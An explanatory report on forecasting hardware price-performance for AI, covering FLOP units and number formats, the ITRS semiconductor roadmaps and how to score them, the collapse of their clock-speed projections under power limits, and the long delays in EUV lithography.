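# Forecasts of AI hardware price-performance and how past roadmaps fared

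## What is forecast, and how a forecast of computing hardware is scored

A forecast of hardware price-performance estimates how much computing speed a dollar will buy in some future year. Forecasts of AI progress often depend on such estimates because training a large model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the price of an operation affects when a company can afford a model of a given size. Since 1992, the semiconductor industry has published tables forecasting its own development 15 years ahead, and governments, chipmakers, economists and statisticians have made their own forecasts. Many of these are now old enough to compare with what happened, which requires common units and rules for measuring how wrong a forecast was.

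### Units

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Chipmakers quote a peak FLOP/s, but real programs reach only a fraction of it, which engineers call utilisation.

Price-performance here means FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price. FLOP per dollar, by contrast, is the total number of operations a dollar buys over a chip's working life, so calculating it also requires assumptions about the chip's years of service and utilisation. For example, a chip that costs $20,000 and has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s has a price-performance of 5 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. Leaving out electricity, a forecaster who assumes four years of service at 30% utilisation gets about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, while one who assumes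 five years at 50% gets about 3.9 × 10^18 for the same chip, roughly twice as much.

The speed of a chip also depends on how many bits each number takes up. Scientific simulation mostly uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits. A 32-bit number holds about seven digits, a 16-bit number two or three, and an 8-bit number about one, while a 4-bit format has at most 16 different values. Neural networks still work well with these less precise numbers, so AI developers have moved to ever shorter formats, while supercomputer rankings have stayed at 64 bits. Designers typically build AI chips so that halving the number of bits roughly doubles the FLOP/s. Going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings, which multiplies the speed on the data sheet by about 16 without any improvement in the transistors. At one doubling every two and a half years, the same gain would take a decade. A comparison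 across years therefore has to use the same format throughout, or at least state the change.

### Moore's law and process nodes

Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is a statement about transistor counts. The industry's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, has the number of components per chip doubling every 18 months; Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002), in *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, give 1.5 to 2 years. Neither price nor speed appears in the law. Getting from transistors to price-performance takes a chain of three factors:

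FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors per dollar) × (FLOP per clock cycle per transistor) × (clock cycles per second)

A forecaster who is right about Moore's law can still be wrong about any of these three factors. Clock frequency can stall, transistors can stop getting cheaper even as they shrink, and a change in chip design can greatly raise the middle factor while the other two stay the same.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. In 2001 its name still referred to half the spacing between neighbouring lines in a DRAM memory chip. ITRS defined a new node as one that shrank this length to about 0.7 times its old value. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, each node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Even then the labels were inconsistent, since 100 nm is not 0.7 times 130 nm and some regions kept an older series of labels whose milestones fell a year earlier.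 Today the label no longer refers to a physical length. Tom's Hardware, in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that the Belgian research centre imec plans a node whose nominal length is smaller than the roughly 0.54 nm repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

### Doubling times

If price-performance doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/d) each year and by 2^(t/d) over t years. A tenfold gain, one order of magnitude (OOM), takes about 3.3 × d years.

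| Doubling time | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 50% | 7.7× | 59× | 3,480× | 5.6 |
| 2.5 years | 32% | 4× | 16× | 256× | 8.3 |
| 4.4 years | 17% | 2.2× | 4.8× | 23× | 14.6 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 3.5 after five years, which a forecaster might tolerate, but by a factor of about 150 after twenty.

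Sources state the same rate in several ways, so rates should be converted to a common form before they are compared. A fourfold rise every three years, the usual form of Moore's law for memory chips, is a doubling time of 1.5 years, or growth of 59% a year. Falling prices are easier to convert wrongly. The industry roadmaps were founded on the premise that the cost per function (such as one bit of memory or one transistor) would keep falling by about 25% a year. When the price falls by 25%, a dollar buys 33% more, so the doubling time is 2.4 years. Misreading the 25% as growth in what a dollar buys would give a doubling time of 3.1 years.

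### The industry roadmaps

The American roadmaps grew out of worry about foreign competition. In April 1991 a presidential advisory committee and the White House science office sponsored a workshop, MicroTech 2000, on whether US firms could have a 0.12-micron (120 nm) manufacturing process by 2000, about one generation ahead of the expected schedule. Spencer and Seidel, who write from inside SEMATECH, the US chipmakers' research consortium, report in *International Technology Roadmaps* that the industry broadly believed it could go faster but doubted that going faster would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' trade body, then took over the work. Its committee, chaired by Moore, replaced the single goal with a schedule of needs for five successive generations, out to 2007.

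About 200 people met for three days in Irving, Texas, in November 1992 to settle that schedule. Eleven working groups, on topics such as lithography and packaging, had drafted and revised their parts beforehand. The groups alternated between joint and separate sessions to reach agreement, then took unresolved issues to an open debate at the end. In 1994, almost 300 people met in Boulder for only a day because the groups had reached most of their agreements in advance.

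The source of the rate of progress matters more for scoring than any of this. The organisers of the 1994 edition started from the assumption that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts challenged this but could not agree on a schedule for a slowdown, so the assumption stood and the experts worked out what it would require. In the 2001 edition, the central committee similarly drew up the overall table first, in part to supply a "top-down business incentive" against the working groups' habit of caution. A consensus of hundreds of engineers on a date is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because few of them estimated the date independently.

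After a third US edition in 1997, the association invited Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to join, and the national roadmap became the ITRS. The committee fully revised the roadmap in odd-numbered years until 2013, according to *Issue of ITRS* from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered. Just over half worked for chipmakers, and nearly all the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes.

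The ITRS ended in 2015. IEEE's *What is the IRDS™?* dates its successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), to May 2016, when IEEE, the engineers' professional body, became its sponsor. The IRDS covers whole systems as well as chips. Its "More Moore" chapter is the closest equivalent to the old ITRS tables. According to IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), the chapter sets requirements for mass-produced logic and memory over 15 years. The latest edition listed in IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* is a 2025 update, and the programme in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* lists 14 teams reporting at a workshop in Granada in May 2026.

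### Red cells

The tables used colour to warn where chipmakers lacked a solution. In the 2001 edition, white meant that they had a manufacturable solution and were optimising it, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew of a solution that inspired reasonable confidence. Participants called the point where a row turned red the "red brick wall". In 1997 the US association was already uneasy about the amount of red and wrote of a "100 nm barrier". The 1999 edition put the wall at 2005, and in 2001 the editors thought the industry might hit it as early as 2003.

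According to ITRS, red covered two opinions. Experts either expected the industry to reach the value eventually, perhaps late, by some means not yet in sight, or expected it never to do so, because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end. The colour does not distinguish these opinions, so nobody can turn a red cell into a probability, but it is still much more informative than a bare number. The editors complained that readers tended to take every figure as "on the road to sure implementation" whatever its colour, and called this a serious mistake. Copying a figure from the long-term columns into a spreadsheet without its colour repeats that mistake.

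### Predictions, targets and plans

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and a wrong one counts against whoever made it, while a target is a level someone wants to reach. MicroTech 2000 was a target, so missing it would not have shown that its sponsors believed anything false.

A coordinating plan is harder to classify. *Introduction to Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia, 1997) defines a technology roadmap as the product of a cooperative planning process. Companies cooperate because a new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and test equipment from different suppliers at about the same time, and a supplier that was ready before the others would lose money. A shared target date helps all of them even if it turns out to be somewhat wrong.

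Publishing such a date can also change the outcome. Suppliers may invest to meet it, which helps make it come true, or companies may try to beat it, which can make it wrong. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) reports that leading companies treated its tables as targets to beat. The association expected many of its figures to be obsolete within two or three years and counted this as a sign of success, which is reasonable for a plan but strange for a forecast.

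The roadmaps mix needs, targets, estimates and predictions. The 1997 edition describes itself as a roadmap of "technology needs, not solutions". The 2001 foreword says the document predicts the industry's main trends, while the introduction offers targets and a "best current estimate". IEEE calls the present roadmap "a set of predictions". The fair approach is to apply the same arithmetic to every published number, since readers have used them all as predictions, and to keep track of what kind of statement each one was before blaming anyone for a miss.

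Blame would be hard to assign in any case. On feature size alone, the MicroTech 2000 target was fairly accurate. Many had thought it uneconomic, but the industry met it about a year late, reaching the 130 nm node (123.7 nm in the unrounded ITRS figures) in 2001. The 1994 consensus schedule had put 130 nm in 2004.

### Scoring rules

The simplest score is the forecast divided by the outcome for the same quantity in the same year. Errors in exponential trends multiply, so a ratio suits them better than a difference. For price-performance, a ratio above 1 means the forecaster was too optimistic.

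The error in years is the gap between the date a forecast gave for reaching some level and the date that level was reached. The actual doubling time, d, connects the two scores. If price-performance keeps to its trend, a forecast that is too high by a factor R comes true d × log2(R) years late. Even a ratio that looks mild can therefore mean a long delay where progress is slow. A forecast that is too high by a factor of 2 comes true 1.7 years late at the fastest rate in the table above and 4.4 years late at the slowest.

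Both scores can mislead if they come from a single date, because an exponential forecast can be wrong about its starting level, its slope, or both. Suppose a forecaster overestimates today's price-performance by a factor of 3, perhaps by using a bulk price that most buyers are not offered, but correctly assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years. The forecast will be 3 times too high after both ten and twenty years, and every milestone will come about four years late. Another forecaster gets today's level right but assumes a doubling time of 2.5 years when the true figure is 4.4. This forecast will be 3.3 times too high after ten years and 11 times too high after twenty. A single check at ten years can't distinguish the first error, which one correction would fix permanently, from the second, which keeps growing.

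The early roadmaps offer a real case, and it is less tidy. (Their tables also had rows for clock speed, which went wrong much more badly than the feature sizes here.)

| Feature size | Date in the 1994 edition | Date in the 1997 edition | Date reached, from the 2001 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | 1998 | 1997 | 1997 |
| 180 nm | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 nm | 2004 | 2003 | 2001 |
| 100 nm | 2007 | 2006 | |
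| 70 nm | 2010 | 2009 | |

In 1997 the Semiconductor Industry Association treated the error in its 1994 roadmap mainly as one of level, meaning that the dates were off by a fixed amount. Chips at 250 nm were shipping a year early, so the association brought the schedule forward by about a year and kept the long-run shrink in feature size at 10.5% a year. But the industry's lead over the 1994 dates grew from one year to two, and then to three by 2001, so the error was one of slope: the forecast rate was too slow. According to ITRS, the actual shrink between 1995 and 2001 was about 16% a year. The 1997 group had seen the faster pace and used it for near-term dates, but returned to the old three-year cycle from 100 nm onwards. The 2001 edition also returned to that cycle, from 2001 onwards.

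The size of an error also depends on the unit. The 1994 edition forecast 180 nm for 2001, when the industry was at 130 nm, a ratio of 1.4 in length and 1.9 in transistors per unit area. The dates are imprecise too. The 1994 table used the first shipment of a memory chip, the 1997 table used the first shipment of more than 10,000 units, and the 2001 table used the date when two companies were each making 10,000 a month. A one-year difference between editions can therefore partly come from a change of definition.

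## Clock-speed projections in the ITRS and the limit set by power

Clock speed is the last factor in the chain from transistors to price-performance, and the roadmaps' projections for it were badly wrong. A processor's clock is an electrical signal that synchronizes its circuits. At each tick, the circuits pass on their results and start the next step, so a 2 GHz processor takes two billion steps per second. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) lists clocks of 100 MHz in 1991, 400 MHz in 1997, 2.0 GHz in 2001 and 3.8 GHz in 2005. Clock speed therefore grew 26% a year from 1991 to 1997, 50% a year from 1997 to 2001 and 17% a year from 2001 to 2005. After that, mass-market processors stayed near 4 GHz.

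### The tables against shipped processors

All figures below are in GHz.

| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | | 1.7 | | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 4.7 | about 4 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 5.9 | about 4 |
| 2013 | | 19.3 | 7.3 | about 4 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 9.2 | about 4 |
| 2022 | | | 14.3 | 4 to 6 |

The 2001 column comes from *ITRS-2001 Overview* by Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's working group on chip design. The 2007 column comes from the ITRS *Executive Summary* (2007), where the heading gives the unit as MHz but the values are plainly in GHz. The range for 2022 allows for desktop chips that run at 5 to 6 GHz in short bursts on a few cores.

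The 1999 edition's clock-speed forecast for 2005 was only 9% too high. In 2001 the working group raised that forecast by a quarter, which made it 36% too high. Clock speeds had just risen fivefold in four years, and the group probably gave this too much weight. The 2001 table was too high by a factor of 2.9 for 2010 and 7 for 2016. Mass-market processors have still not reached the 11.5 GHz that the table gave for 2010, so the error in years cannot yet be calculated.

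*Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, a book chapter written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, predicted 10 GHz within five years, and Intel was publicly making similar promises.

Kahng's slides include a more cautious scenario from the 2000 update of the roadmap. This scenario assumed no innovation beyond shorter transistor gates. Clock speed started at 0.6 GHz in 1999 and doubled every four years until 2005, then every six, which gives 1.7 GHz for 2005 and 4.8 GHz for 2014. The 2014 figure is close to what manufacturers sold, but only because the scenario's 2005 level was less than half the true one and its growth after 2005 was much too fast, and these two errors nearly cancelled.

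### How the working group computed the clock

The clock speeds in the 2001 table follow from the delay of a logic gate and the number of such delays in one clock cycle. Engineers estimate the time a transistor needs to switch as CV/I, the charge it has to move (capacitance C times voltage V) divided by the current I that moves it. A more practical unit is the fanout-of-4 (FO4) delay, which is the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate, when it drives a load of four times its own input capacitance. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) puts the FO4 delay at roughly 14 times CV/I. The working group expected the number of FO4 delays in one clock cycle to fall to 16 and stay there.

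clock frequency = 1 / (16 × 14 × CV/I)

The transistor plan that Kahng reproduces lists a CV/I of 0.66 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for 2007. From this, the formula, which has no term for heat, gives a cycle of 148 picoseconds, or 6.8 GHz, compared with 6.7 GHz in the table. For 2016 the plan lists 0.16 picoseconds, which gives 27.9 GHz, compared with 28.8 GHz in the table, a difference that rounding can explain.

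### Fewer logic stages per cycle

About half of the earlier rise in clock speed came from faster transistors, and about half came from doing less work in each cycle. Designers split the handling of an instruction into steps, like stations on an assembly line, and put a small storage circuit called a flip-flop between steps. The cycle has to be long enough for the slowest step, so splitting the work into more, shorter steps allows a higher clock speed even with the same transistors.

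According to ITRS, the clock had historically doubled with each process generation, with a factor of 1.4 from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shorter steps. A cycle lasted 32 FO4 delays at 180 nm and 26 at 130 nm. (That last change is a factor of only 1.2, so the gain may already have been shrinking.)

The working group knew this could not continue and gave three reasons. First, a clean clock pulse needs a cycle of at least 6 to 8 FO4 delays. Second, each flip-flop takes 2 to 3 delays, which is a larger share of a shorter cycle. Three delays take up 12% of a 26-delay cycle and 25% of a 12-delay cycle. Third, a processor constantly has to add two 64-bit numbers and read its nearest memory cache, and the group thought these operations set a practical lower limit of 14 to 16 delays. If an addition takes longer than one cycle, any instruction that needs the sum has to wait, so the higher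 clock speed gains little.

The 2001 table projected that clock speed would triple between 2001 and 2005. Faster transistors accounted for a factor of 1.9, and cutting the cycle from 26 delays to 16 accounted for a factor of 1.6. That left no room to reduce the delays per cycle further, so all growth after 2005 had to come from faster transistors.

Two years later, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2003) lowered the minimum cycle from 16 delays to 12, on the grounds that advances in circuits and architecture since 2001 had made shorter cycles feasible. With the transistor speeds of the 2001 plan, that change alone would raise the clock speed by a third, to about 9 GHz in 2007 and 38 GHz in 2016. The same edition also warned that the heat limits of affordable packaging "discourage very deep pipelining", which means splitting the work into many short steps. ITRS kept the limit of 12 in 2005. By then,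 Intel and AMD were using their extra transistors to put two processors on one chip, according to the blog post *Live Law, Dying Corollaries* (2005).

### Dennard scaling

Whether faster transistors can run at full speed depends on heat. A chip turns the electrical power that it draws into heat, and as the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains, a cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as it arises or the chip gets hotter. Most of the power used to go into switching:

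switching power = (share of circuits switching per cycle) × C × V² × f

where C is the total capacitance of the circuits, V the supply voltage and f the clock frequency. Each switch charges or discharges a small capacitance, which costs energy in proportion to C × V², and the frequency determines how often this happens.

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. If engineers reduce the transistor's dimensions and voltage to 0.7 times their old values, its capacitance falls by the same factor and it switches 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its old value. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so each square centimetre gives off as much heat as before. As long as this scaling worked, every generation brought more and faster transistors without increasing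 that heat.

Chipmakers did not follow the recipe exactly. According to ITRS, they had been lowering the voltage by only 15% per generation and doubling the clock speed. The table shows the effect of each policy over one generation.

| Change over one generation | Dennard's recipe | Historical practice | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
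| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the share of circuits that switch stays the same, historical practice doubles the heat per unit area with every generation. Early chips ran cool enough for this to continue until they reached the limits of affordable cooling. Part of the growth in clock speed during the 1990s therefore came from using up this thermal margin, which the industry could do only once.

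### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor in a logic circuit is a switch that turns on or off as its control voltage crosses a threshold. The further the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, the more current the transistor carries when on, and the faster it switches. Lowering only the supply voltage would slow the transistor, so Dennard's recipe requires lowering the threshold too.

A transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks a little current. This leakage grows tenfold for roughly every 60 to 100 millivolts that the threshold is lowered. The exact figure depends mainly on temperature, so making the transistor smaller does not help. Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in 1974 that this behaviour does not scale. The leakage hardly mattered for decades because high thresholds kept it tiny.

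The 2001 plan for high-performance transistors, in Kahng's slides, shows where the recipe was leading:

| | 2001 | 2005 | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply voltage (V) | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Threshold voltage (V) | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Leakage when off (µA per µm of width) | 0.01 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| Current when on (µA per µm of width) | 926 | 924 | 1,091 | 1,507 |

In 2001 a transistor that was on carried about 90,000 times as much current as one that was off. By 2016 the ratio would have fallen to 150. Leaking transistors draw power even when idle, and most of the transistors on a processor are idle at any moment. Kahng listed heat from leakage as a serious problem, particularly from 2007 onwards. The remedies he named were using slower, less leaky transistors wherever speed was not essential and switching off idle blocks.

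Manufacturing made matters worse, since no two transistors are identical. Naffziger (2006) showed a batch of chips whose top speeds differed by a factor of 1.25 and whose leakage differed by a factor of more than 3. The smallest gates on a chip determine how much it leaks and the slowest ones how fast it can run, so designers have to leave a margin when setting the threshold voltage. Current also leaked through the layer that insulates the gate. The plan was to thin this layer from 2.2 nm to 0.9 nm, at which point electrons tunnel through it. New insulating materials, which Intel introduced in 2007, largely solved this second problem but did not stop the below-threshold leakage.

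Chipmakers therefore stopped lowering the voltage at around 1 V. In that case, shown in the last column of the scaling table, even a 1.4-fold rise in clock speed doubles the heat per unit area. Raising the voltage to gain speed was not a solution because, as Naffziger noted, power rises with the square of the voltage.

### The power that the 2001 table implied

A rough calculation shows how far the 2001 table was from anything a manufacturer could have sold. It starts with a processor that draws 120 W at 3.8 GHz on 90 nm technology, about the state of the art in 2005, and scales it to the 28.8 GHz and 22 nm that the table gave for 2016. The silicon stays at 310 mm², the roadmap's assumed area for server processors, and the same share of circuits switches in each cycle.

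Four generations lie between 90 nm and 22 nm. Each one doubles the number of transistors and cuts the capacitance of each to 0.7, so the total capacitance grows by 1.4 per generation and by 4 overall. The clock is 7.6 times as fast. If the voltage does not change, the power is

120 W × 4 × 7.6 ≈ 3,600 W

or nearly 1,200 W per square centimetre. If the voltage instead falls as planned, from 0.9 V to 0.4 V, then V² shrinks to a fifth and the power comes to about 720 W, or 230 W per square centimetre. That leaves out leakage, which the lower voltage would have made far worse.

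ITRS expected affordable air cooling to handle 50 W per square centimetre by 2016. The fixed-voltage chip exceeds this by a factor of 24 and the low-voltage chip by almost 5. The working group had done a similar calculation, and warned in its chapter of the 2001 edition that if designers kept to their old methods, processors would draw more than 20 times as much power by 2016 as their packages could handle. The alternative was to cut the amount of logic or how often it switched.

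In the 2003 edition the excess had shrunk to "nearly 4×", mostly because the editors had raised the cooling limit at the end of the roadmap from 50 to 200 W per square centimetre. Multiplying the limit by the excess gives an expected heat of over 1,000 W per square centimetre in the 2001 edition and just under 800 in the 2003 edition. The 2005 edition repeated both the 200 W limit and the "nearly 4×" excess.

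The roadmap's contributors had seen the power problem well before clocks stalled. They described it in the text but left it out of the formula used to produce the table, so a reader who looked only at the table could not have known about it.

### The 2007 revision

In 2007 the working group added a power limit to its clock-speed model. Processors had settled at about 120 W because of packaging and cooling costs and the effect of heat on reliability, and the group assumed that power would stay flat. Its model started at 4.7 GHz and allowed clock speed to increase by a factor of at most 1.25 per generation, even with aggressive low-power design. A note to the frequency table attributes this limit to the recent slowdown in clock speeds and the need to keep a chip within an affordable 200 W. The ITRS described the resulting growth as "approximately only 8%" a year or less.

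The 2007 edition's clock-speed projection for 2010 was half the 2001 edition's, and its projection for 2016 was a third of the earlier one. The 2005 edition had projected that clocks would speed up as fast as transistors, at about 17% a year. The 2007 edition kept that rate for transistors but projected slower growth for clocks, to save power. Over the 15 years of its table, transistors would become almost 11 times as fast and clocks only 3 times as fast.

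Even the new forecast was too high. IBM sold a 4.7 GHz server processor in 2007, so the fastest chips could reach the forecast's starting level, but mass-market chips did not follow its 8% annual growth. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.8 for 2013, 2.3 for 2016, and between 2.4 and 3.6 for 2022, depending on whether one counts short bursts of higher speed. The 2011 edition lowered the growth rate again, to 4% a year, but it also changed the quantity it measured, so its levels are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Each revision moved towards the observed growth rate but did not reach it. Forecasters commonly correct too little after a trend breaks, since they tend to treat part of the break as temporary.

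### Were the figures targets?

The roadmap's clock figures can be defended as targets that should not be scored as predictions, and there is some support for this. Kahng listed "'Requirement' vs. 'Prediction'" among the tensions within the roadmap, and in *The Technology Roadmap* (2010) he described the document as structured around requirements. The editions carried a notice, which also appears on the cover of ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2011), that they were for "technology assessment only" and took no account of commercial considerations for individual products. On this view, the table gave the speeds that the technology had to make possible, whether or not anyone would sell such a chip, and its red cells were a further warning against reading the figures as predictions.

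The history of the clock row also supports the defence. According to the 2001 chapter on system drivers, the industry had interpreted past clock trends as requirements for the switching speed of future transistors. Transistor engineers then planned for a gain of 17% a year, the historical rate, and the design group converted the planned transistor speeds back into clock speeds. Because this reasoning was partly circular, the projected clock speeds carried little independent evidence about what would happen.

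The wording gives the defence less support. The ITRS foreword of 2001 used the word "predicts", and the design chapters from 2001 to 2005 state that after the 90 nm generation clocks "will advance only with device performance" unless designers find new approaches. That is a claim about the future, and its condition concerns how clocks might do better. The 2007 edition calls the same row a forecast.

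The 2007 revision is stronger evidence. When clock speeds stalled, the editors kept the 17% figure for transistors as a target but lowered the clock figure to match the market. If both rows had been targets in the same sense, a slowdown in products would have been no reason to change only one of them. In addition, a plan has to be achievable as a whole, but the 2001 clock figures conflicted with the power limits in the same edition. A split between committees can't explain the conflict, at least in 2007, when a single working group was responsible for the models of both clock frequency and power, according to ITRS's *Design* (2007).

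The defence therefore works fairly well for the transistor speeds but poorly for the clock speeds. It is also little help to anyone who used the clock figures to forecast computing power, because computers turned out slower than those figures regardless of what the editors had meant.

### What the miss meant for performance per dollar

A forecaster in 2001 could have estimated price-performance by combining rows of the roadmap. The edition assumed that processors would keep a constant area and that their logic and memory would double with each generation. Its five generations between 2001 and 2016 implied 32 times as many transistors, and it projected a clock 17 times as fast. If the price of a processor and the work each transistor did per cycle stayed the same, a dollar would have bought about 550 times as much computing after 15 years, a doubling time of 1.65 years. The clock actually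 only doubled, from 2 to about 4 GHz. With the other assumptions unchanged, this reduces the gain to 64 times, less than an eighth of the projection, and lengthens the doubling time to 2.5 years.

Designers responded to the power limit by using transistors differently. They had previously used many of them to make a single processor more elaborate, which improved performance little for the area added. According to Pollack's rule, an observation cited in the ITRS chapter, a new design takes two to three times the area of the old one but delivers only 1.4 to 1.6 times the performance. Two copies of the old design take twice the area and deliver up to twice the performance, if the software can divide its work between them.

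Several slower processors also need less power than one fast one. In the chapter's example, two cores (complete processors on one chip) running at half the frequency and half the voltage do the same work for a quarter of the switching power. Leakage limits this saving too, because a voltage already close to its floor can't be halved. If the voltage can fall only to 0.85 times its original value, the two cores still use 72% of the original switching power.

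The 2001 edition got the direction of processor design right, although it projected multicore chips too early and clock speeds far too high. It projected several cores per chip from the 130 nm generation onwards and predicted that specialised engines would take over work such as graphics. It stated that hardware built for one task could be up to 10,000 times as power-efficient as a general-purpose processor. It also predicted that marketing would shift from frequency to throughput, the total work done per second.

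Graphics processors (GPUs) took the approach furthest. They contain thousands of simple arithmetic units, which run at lower clock speeds than a desktop processor but together perform far more operations per second. Of the three factors, clock speed stopped contributing, while operations per cycle per transistor rose. The 2007 edition's plan for home entertainment devices, as Kahng reports it, had a single chip reaching 220 trillion FLOP/s by 2022. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from that year, is rated at about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, though under 70 trillion with 32-bit ones. The H100 is far too expensive for a home entertainment device, so it does not confirm the forecast on price, but it does show that a chip could reach such a throughput without the 14 GHz clock that the same edition expected for 2022.

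The gains from parallel hardware depend on the program. If each step of a program needs the result of the previous one, the program runs on a single core and extra cores speed it up little. For such programs, the end of clock growth was a lasting loss in performance per dollar. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of units can share that work. A forecaster who concluded from the stalled clock that computing in general had stopped getting cheaper would therefore have been too pessimistic, the opposite of the roadmap's error.

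## Repeated delays of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Once clock speeds stalled, hardware progress depended even more on fitting more transistors onto a chip. That depends on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. In the 1990s, the industry expected to need a much shorter wavelength within about ten years. It eventually chose extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light of 13.5 nm, which reached volume production in 2019, roughly 10 to 14 years later than most early forecasts. Transistor density kept rising during the delay.

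### Wavelength and resolution

A lithography machine, or scanner, illuminates a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip and projects a reduced image of it onto a wafer. A light-sensitive chemical on the wafer, the resist, records the image. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Lithography* (2005) gives the limit on how fine the pattern can be:

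smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics focus onto the wafer. The factor k1 depends on the resist and on how engineers shape the mask and the illumination, but it cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure.

Chip factories have used 193 nm light since the early 2000s. In its most refined form, with a numerical aperture (NA) of 1.35 and a k1 of about 0.28, this technology prints a half-pitch of 40 nm. The EUV scanners of 2019, with an NA of 0.33, reach about 13 nm. EUV's wavelength is 14 times shorter, but its lines are only three times finer because its optics have a much smaller NA.

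In 2001 nobody knew how small a feature 193 nm light could eventually print. *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Lithography* (2001) forecast that conventional light sources, including a planned one at 157 nm, would suffice through the 65 nm generation in 2007 but not for the 45 nm generation, due in 2010.

### How an EUV machine works

EUV light comes from molten tin. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, a generator releases 50,000 tin droplets per second, each 25 micrometres wide, into a vacuum chamber. A carbon dioxide laser hits every droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Only about 5% of the laser's energy becomes EUV. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the scanner, but tin gradually builds up on the mirror and reduces the amount of light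 it reflects.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so scanners work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and still absorbs about 30% of the light (Shilov, 2016, *EUV Lithography Makes Good Progress, Still Not Ready for Prime Time*). The light bounces off about ten surfaces inside the scanner. If each reflects 70%, about 3% of the light is left, close to the 4% that Semiconductor Engineering reports. The mask is a mirror too, and a tiny flaw in its layers can spoil every chip it prints.

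### Forecast dates against the outcome

The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images to a sceptical audience in 1986. In 1997 Intel and other US chipmakers set up a consortium, EUV LLC, to turn the idea into a product. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that the consortium aimed to have a factory-ready machine "on the floor in 2004". The Dutch company ASML, by then the only firm still developing an EUV machine, shipped the first production system in 2013.

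Forecast dates for volume production slipped similarly. Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) describes what the industry expected in the late 1990s, and *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009* (Halfhill, 2003) reported Intel's plan. An undated SemiWiki post describes a talk in which Wally Rhines, then head of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, traced how the expected date had moved. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's history, includes a forecast by Jos Benschop, who started the company's EUV programme. The roadmap's dates come from the 2001 and 2005 chapters and from ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* (2003).

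| Date of statement | Forecaster | Forecast for volume production | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1990s | Industry roadmap, for any new lithography | 2005 | 14 |
| Late 1990s | General industry expectation | 2005–06, at 65 nm | 13–14 |
| Not given | Benschop, ASML | 2006 | 13 |
| 2001 | ITRS | 2007 at 65 nm or 2010 at 45 nm, as one option | 9–12 |
| February 2003 | Intel | 2009 at 32 nm, after pilot production at 45 nm in 2007–08 | 10 |
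| 2003 | ITRS | 2010 at 45 nm, but "more likely later"; first option listed for 32 nm in 2013 | 6–9 |
| 2005 | Industry, according to Rhines | 2011 | 8 |
| 2005 | ITRS | 2013 at 32 nm, as the likeliest option | 6 |
| 2006 | Industry, according to Rhines | 2013 | 6 |
| April 2014 | Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive | 2016 | 3 |
| About 2016 | Intel and Samsung | 2018 or 2019, at 7 nm | 0–1 |
| February 2018 | ASML | 2019 | 0 |

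Yen's *EUV lithography* reports that the technology reached volume production in 2019, at the 7 nm logic node. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, were the first to do this. Intel, which had paid for much of the early research, did not follow until 2023.

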